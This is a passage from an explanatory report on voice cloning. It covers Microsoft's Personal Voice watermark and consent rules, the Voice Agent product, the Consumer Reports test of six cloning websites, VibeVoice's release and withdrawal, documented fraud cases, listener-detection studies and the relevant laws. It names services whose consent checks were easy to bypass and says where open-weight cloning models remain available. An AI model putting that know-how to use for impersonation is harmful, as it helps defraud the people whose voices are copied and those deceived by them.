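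They divided the audio into high, middle and low frequencies and used different techniques in different bands. One technique spreads a small message across a wide range of frequencies, so that some of it survives if part of the sound is lost. Another helps the detector find its place in the recording. A secret 96-bit key determines the exact settings, and the detector needs the same key. Each second of audio can hold 32 bits, enough for about four billion different labels. The software also adjusts the signal's strength to what people can hear. When judges compared clips with and without the watermark on a scale from −3 to 3, the average difference was less than 0.05.

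The team then tested whether the watermark survived ordinary handling.

| Condition | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered audio | Over 99.9% |
| Compression by a codec | Over 97.8% |
| Echo in a room | Over 97.0% |
| Added background music | Over 96.7% |
| Played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | Over 95.3% |

Microsoft has since reported an average detection rate of over 99.7% for Personal Voice after audio editing. The average doesn't show how low the rate might be for the worst kind of edit, which a fraudster could choose. For example, rates of 100% after nine kinds of edit and 97% after a tenth would still average 99.7%.

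A detection rate doesn't measure how often the software finds a watermark that isn't there. Suppose a news organisation checks 10,000 clips, ten of which came from Personal Voice. The detector would probably find all ten. If it also flagged 1% of the others by mistake, about 100 of the 110 flagged clips would be false alarms. If the error rate were one in a million, a flag would be close to proof. Cui and colleagues did not publish a false-alarm rate for their version.

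A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Speechify's *API*, a guide to a competing company's detector, warns that the absence of a watermark does not prove that a voice is human. The clip may be too short, someone may have changed its speed, or it may come from another company's software, which Microsoft's detector would not be expected to recognise.

Most people cannot run the test, because Microsoft makes the detector available only to eligible customers who request it by email. A bank with the right kind of account might get it, but someone who has just had a suspicious call from a relative will not.

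### Voices that answer questions

On 30 October 2026 Microsoft showed how to combine Personal Voice with a chatbot that answers from a company's documents. *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* describes the product, Voice Agent. A business connects its manuals or policies, chooses a voice and a face, and can then talk to the agent. The voice comes from a short sample and a recorded consent statement, and the face from an authorised photograph and a consent video.

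In the demonstration, the agent answers a question about Theodore Roosevelt's conservation work, gives an example when asked, and declines to supply Microsoft's latest share price because the documents do not contain it. Its voice and face are ready-made. Microsoft suggests that businesses might use the voice of a course instructor, a familiar member of the personnel department or an expert holding "office hours". It presents these as starting points to adapt to an approved use and says they are not real deployments.

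These ideas are hard to reconcile with the rule that a personal voice in an application must not read open-ended content. The customer chooses the documents, but a language model composes each answer to whatever the user asks, and nobody at the company reads the answer before the voice speaks it.

Microsoft could argue that these agents' output is still constrained, but it should then say how much freedom "constrained" allows. The agents draw on selected material, and customers can instruct them to admit when they have no answer. The original rules also listed voice assistants in smart devices as an example of an acceptable use, and people can ask an assistant almost anything. But an assistant that writes new replies differs from one that picks from prepared replies, and an instruction to stay within the documents is only as reliable as the model that follows it.

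If the museum curator in the earlier example had a Custom Neural Voice approved for self-authored content, it could read only the curator's own essays. For Voice Agent, however, Microsoft suggests a museum guide that speaks in a curator's voice and answers visitors from information about the exhibits. If a visitor asked whether a painting was looted, the guide would reply in the curator's voice with an answer the curator had never seen.

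For well-known people, Microsoft advises customers to let the speaker edit or approve what the voice will say. That works for a script. With a live agent, the speaker can approve the documents and try some awkward questions beforehand, but can read the agent's answers only after visitors have heard them, and only if the customer keeps transcripts. The same applies to phone calls, which callers can also record. When Microsoft made voice agents generally available on 18 November 2026, businesses could connect them to their existing phone systems and call centres.

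## Open voice-cloning tools and the deepfake debate, 2023 to 2026

People who cannot get Microsoft's approval can still copy a voice. They can open an account on a public website, such as ElevenLabs or Speechify, upload a recording and type the words they want to hear. They can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. This takes more skill, but the developer cannot cut them off by closing an account.

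| | Azure | Public websites | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can clone a voice | Businesses that Microsoft has approved, and the users of their apps | Anyone who opens an account, free or for a few dollars | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Proof of consent | Usually a recorded statement in a matching voice | Anything from a ticked box to a recorded phrase in a matching voice | None, unless whoever runs the model adds a check |
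| Disclosure to listeners | A condition of the contract | Depends on the company's terms | Up to the user |
| Watermark | On all Personal Voice audio | On some services | On some models |
| Withdrawing access | Microsoft can cut off a customer | The company can close an account | Impossible for copies people already have |

### The Consumer Reports test

The websites differ widely in how they check consent. In March 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and reported the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* All six companies, which did not include Microsoft, offered voice cloning to the public free or at low cost.

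Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, described the test to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers took publicly available audio of a colleague and tried to clone the voice with each product. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for the user's assurance, such as a ticked box, that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase first. NBC Miami reported that only Descript's safeguard was even somewhat effective, and that a clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

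The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a customer's name, email address or both. Descript had the best consent check of the six companies, but with so little information it would have struggled to identify a customer who got past the check.

Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so the result doesn't show what share of the market lacks a check. Some of the companies also didn't answer its questions, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. But one unauthorised clone is enough to show that a company's check is missing or weak.

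The organisation advised companies to collect credit card details, watermark the audio, block clones of politicians and celebrities, and have speakers read a unique script. It also suggested they consider supervising the cloning instead of selling a do-it-yourself product. Azure's rules already covered much of this.

### Speechify changes its consent check

At least one of the four, Speechify, later tightened its rules. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the company, alleging that it relied on little more than a tick box to verify consent. In August Speechify announced a new consent system for developers who use its voices in their own products. Until then, developers only had to supply the speaker's name and email address. Speechify switched off the old method on 23 September, according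 to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* (2026).

The developer now requests a single-use phrase from Speechify, which the speaker reads aloud before it expires shortly afterwards. Speechify checks that the words are correct and that the voice matches the one to be cloned. This procedure is similar to Azure's but stricter in one respect, because Azure's consent statement has fixed wording apart from the names.

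The complaint may have hurried the change, but Speechify doesn't mention it. The company says that cloning without checking consent was a safety liability, so it gave developers less than its usual 12 months to adapt. Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any made without permission. The new procedure is for developers, whereas the Federation's complaint was largely about Speechify's consumer products.

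### VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice

Microsoft has withheld one voice-cloning model and given another away. VALL-E 2, announced in 2024, could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. In tests on two standard speech datasets, its output scored higher than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker, a result Microsoft called "human parity".

Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes the model as purely a research project, which the company has no plans to put into a product or open to the public. It warns that the model could be used to impersonate particular speakers or deceive voice-identification systems. It says a version for real-world use should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voices and a detector for the synthetic speech. Newspaper headlines collected in the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* called the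 model "too dangerous" to release, which is stronger than Microsoft's own wording.

A year later the company took the opposite course, releasing VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the software. The model was designed for podcasts and other long recordings and could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Users could supply a sample of each speaker's voice for it to copy.

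By 5 September Microsoft had removed the code for generating speech. Microsoft says in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it found people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose, but it gives no examples. At first Microsoft said the code would stay offline until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could not have met that condition, because people already had the software. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

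A volunteer group, vibevoice-community (2025), had made a backup on 4 September. It kept the code available and added tools for training the model further on a new voice. The group says Microsoft took down the models as well as the code. If so, Microsoft later restored the smaller model. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, offered the weights about a year after the company uploaded them.

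Other people distribute copies of the larger model. The page for one copy, Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, prohibits impersonating anyone without "explicit, recorded consent". It also describes an audible announcement that AI generated the speech, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. But the page's cloning instructions include no step for checking a consent recording, and a developer cannot normally log what happens on someone else's computer.

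Removing the VibeVoice code probably deterred some casual users, but it did little to stop anyone willing to search for a copy. If a business misuses Personal Voice, Microsoft can cut off its access and the voice stops working. With VibeVoice, Microsoft fully controlled only the decision to publish, which it could no longer reverse when it removed the code eleven days later.

Microsoft was more careful with its next release, VibeVoice-Realtime, which appeared on 3 December 2025 with a set of fixed voices. The model starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds. Microsoft said it fixed the voices partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes and partly for speed, and told users who wanted a different voice to contact the team. The volunteers confirmed that the released model could not clone voices. Leaving out a feature before release is more reliable than trying to withdraw it afterward, but it also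 keeps the feature from honest users.

Even if Microsoft had recalled every copy of VibeVoice, many alternatives would have remained. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, presented a four-billion-parameter model that copies a voice from a short clip, and put the weights online. VoxCPM2, another downloadable model, covers 30 languages. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, used it to generate most of the training speech for a Turkish system, but did not release that system's weights. About two minutes of additional training on a speaker made the Turkish system's copy considerably closer to the speaker's voice than instant cloning did.

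Some developers want to build consent into open software. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate", which generates a new sentence for each session, such as a statement of consent followed by a remark about the weather. The cloning model starts only after the speaker has read the sentence into a microphone, and it can use that recording as its voice sample. Hugging Face acknowledges that the gate is not foolproof. It also protects people only where the developer installs it, so it suits app makers who want to act responsibly but do not know how.

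### Documented harm

In the best-known case, automated calls to voters before New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. A political consultant and a magician made the voice with ElevenLabs, according to Brookman. NBC Miami reported that the consultant was fined $6 million and that the Federal Communications Commission has since banned AI-generated robocalls.

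Police in Maryland said that a high school's athletic director had used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor work. In an earlier case, the managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 to Hungary, believing the caller was the boss. Brookman does not name the software used in either case, so neither is evidence for or against any supplier, including Microsoft.

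Many frauds do not require a cloned voice. A caller pretending to be from a bank needs only a professional-sounding voice, and any customer can use one of Azure's prebuilt voices without applying. Microsoft's code of conduct forbids such calls, but the approval process for custom voices would not prevent them.

Nobody knows how common voice cloning is in telephone fraud. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, but that total covers all kinds of impersonation, much of which needs no AI. Scammers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. Consumer Reports collected accounts from members who were sure they had heard a relative, but some of those callers may have been good mimics on a poor line.

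### Whether listeners can tell

Researchers have tested whether listeners think a clone sounds like the original speaker and whether they can tell that a voice is synthetic. Clones do well on both tests. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington and colleagues (2025) played participants pairs of clips. The median participant judged the two voices to be the same person 100% of the time when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so participants were not simply answering "same" to everything.

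*VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) found clones less convincing. It collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When a clone was paired with a real recording, listeners thought they were hearing different people in 41% of responses and accepted the clone in the other 59%. They may have already known some of the voices, which would make a poor copy easier to notice, and the cloning software may also have been weaker.

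People are not much better than chance at recognising synthetic speech. Barrington's participants were right about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which the figure was 73%, and hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) put the average for audio at 62%, but that estimate is based on eight results and has a wide margin of error.

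Listeners did even worse with scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts, some human and some synthetic, and scored below chance on average. Many listened for hesitation, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate, and they often mistook real people for machines. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, listeners found clones realistic, but not more realistic than human voices.

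A cloned voice could be harder or easier to detect in a real call than in these experiments. Participants know that some of the voices are fake, while a grandparent who picks up the phone has no such warning but has known the grandchild's voice for years. One woman in New York told Consumer Reports that a caller sounded exactly like her grandson, but she knew at once that it was a scam because he used the wrong name for her. Another woman checked her daughter's location on her phone instead of relying on the voice.

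### Laws that apply whatever the tool

A person who downloads a voice-cloning model is not bound by Microsoft's contract but is still subject to the law. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose that any deepfake they create, including audio, is artificial. Companies that supply systems for generating synthetic audio must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from these. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

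American law has more gaps. The FTC prohibits the impersonation of government officials and businesses, but in March 2025 no federal law specifically forbade copying a person's voice without consent, as Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) noted. Consumer Reports later urged the FTC to resume work on a rule about impersonating individuals. On 20 May 2026, senators introduced a revised NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised copies. It was still a bill in June 2026, when the law firm Fenwick described it in *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026).

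The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act and on "digital forgery" statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington, all of which address unauthorised AI impersonation. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain companies to offer the public a tool for detecting their own AI-generated content. Speechify (2026) cited that law when it opened a watermark checker that anyone can use without an account. Microsoft does not offer such a checker for Personal Voice.

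Labelling laws will have little effect on scammers, who are already breaking fraud laws. They matter more for advertising agencies and political campaigns, which are easy to identify and want to avoid being sued.

### Whether restricting one provider helps

The obvious objection to Microsoft's policy is that an impostor can use another company's tool. ElevenLabs offered voice cloning for $5 in 2025, and the people behind the Biden calls used its service. Biometric Update observed that Microsoft and OpenAI were holding back their voice tools while cheap ones spread. The policy also gives large companies a capable product that their smaller competitors cannot buy.

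The policy looks stranger beside VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model that Microsoft recommends only for research. Azure's rules shut out the self-published author with a memoir to narrate, but that author could have downloaded VibeVoice from Microsoft's own page with no consent check.

Microsoft's defenders can reply that convenience matters to criminals too. Cohney, a researcher interviewed by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, suspects that most groups behind family-emergency scams use simple web tools rather than sophisticated software. If so, open-weight models are less of a problem for now than the websites, and each website that adds a proper check removes an easy option. But there are hundreds of these services, and dishonest customers turned away by one can easily move to another. Microsoft's restrictions alone therefore probably prevent only a small amount of fraud, though they do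 keep another capable service from adding to it.

Approval helps more clearly after something goes wrong, because Microsoft knows which customer to pursue, while a company that asks only for an email address may have no one to pursue. This helps most against misuse by a customer's own staff, who cannot easily use a false name.

Microsoft's example may have influenced other companies. Microsoft required recorded consent in 2021, Consumer Reports recommended a similar requirement for the whole industry in 2025, and Speechify adopted one for developers in 2026. There is no sign that Speechify was copying Microsoft, but a large working service makes it harder for competitors to argue that such checks are impractical.

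Speechify's version, however, is open to small developers, which weakens the case for admitting only managed customers. Microsoft could ask smaller customers for a verified payment card and a recording of a newly worded consent statement, much as Consumer Reports suggested. This would let the memoir's author finish the audiobook, but some fraudsters would use stolen cards, so Microsoft would still need to limit what new customers could do.
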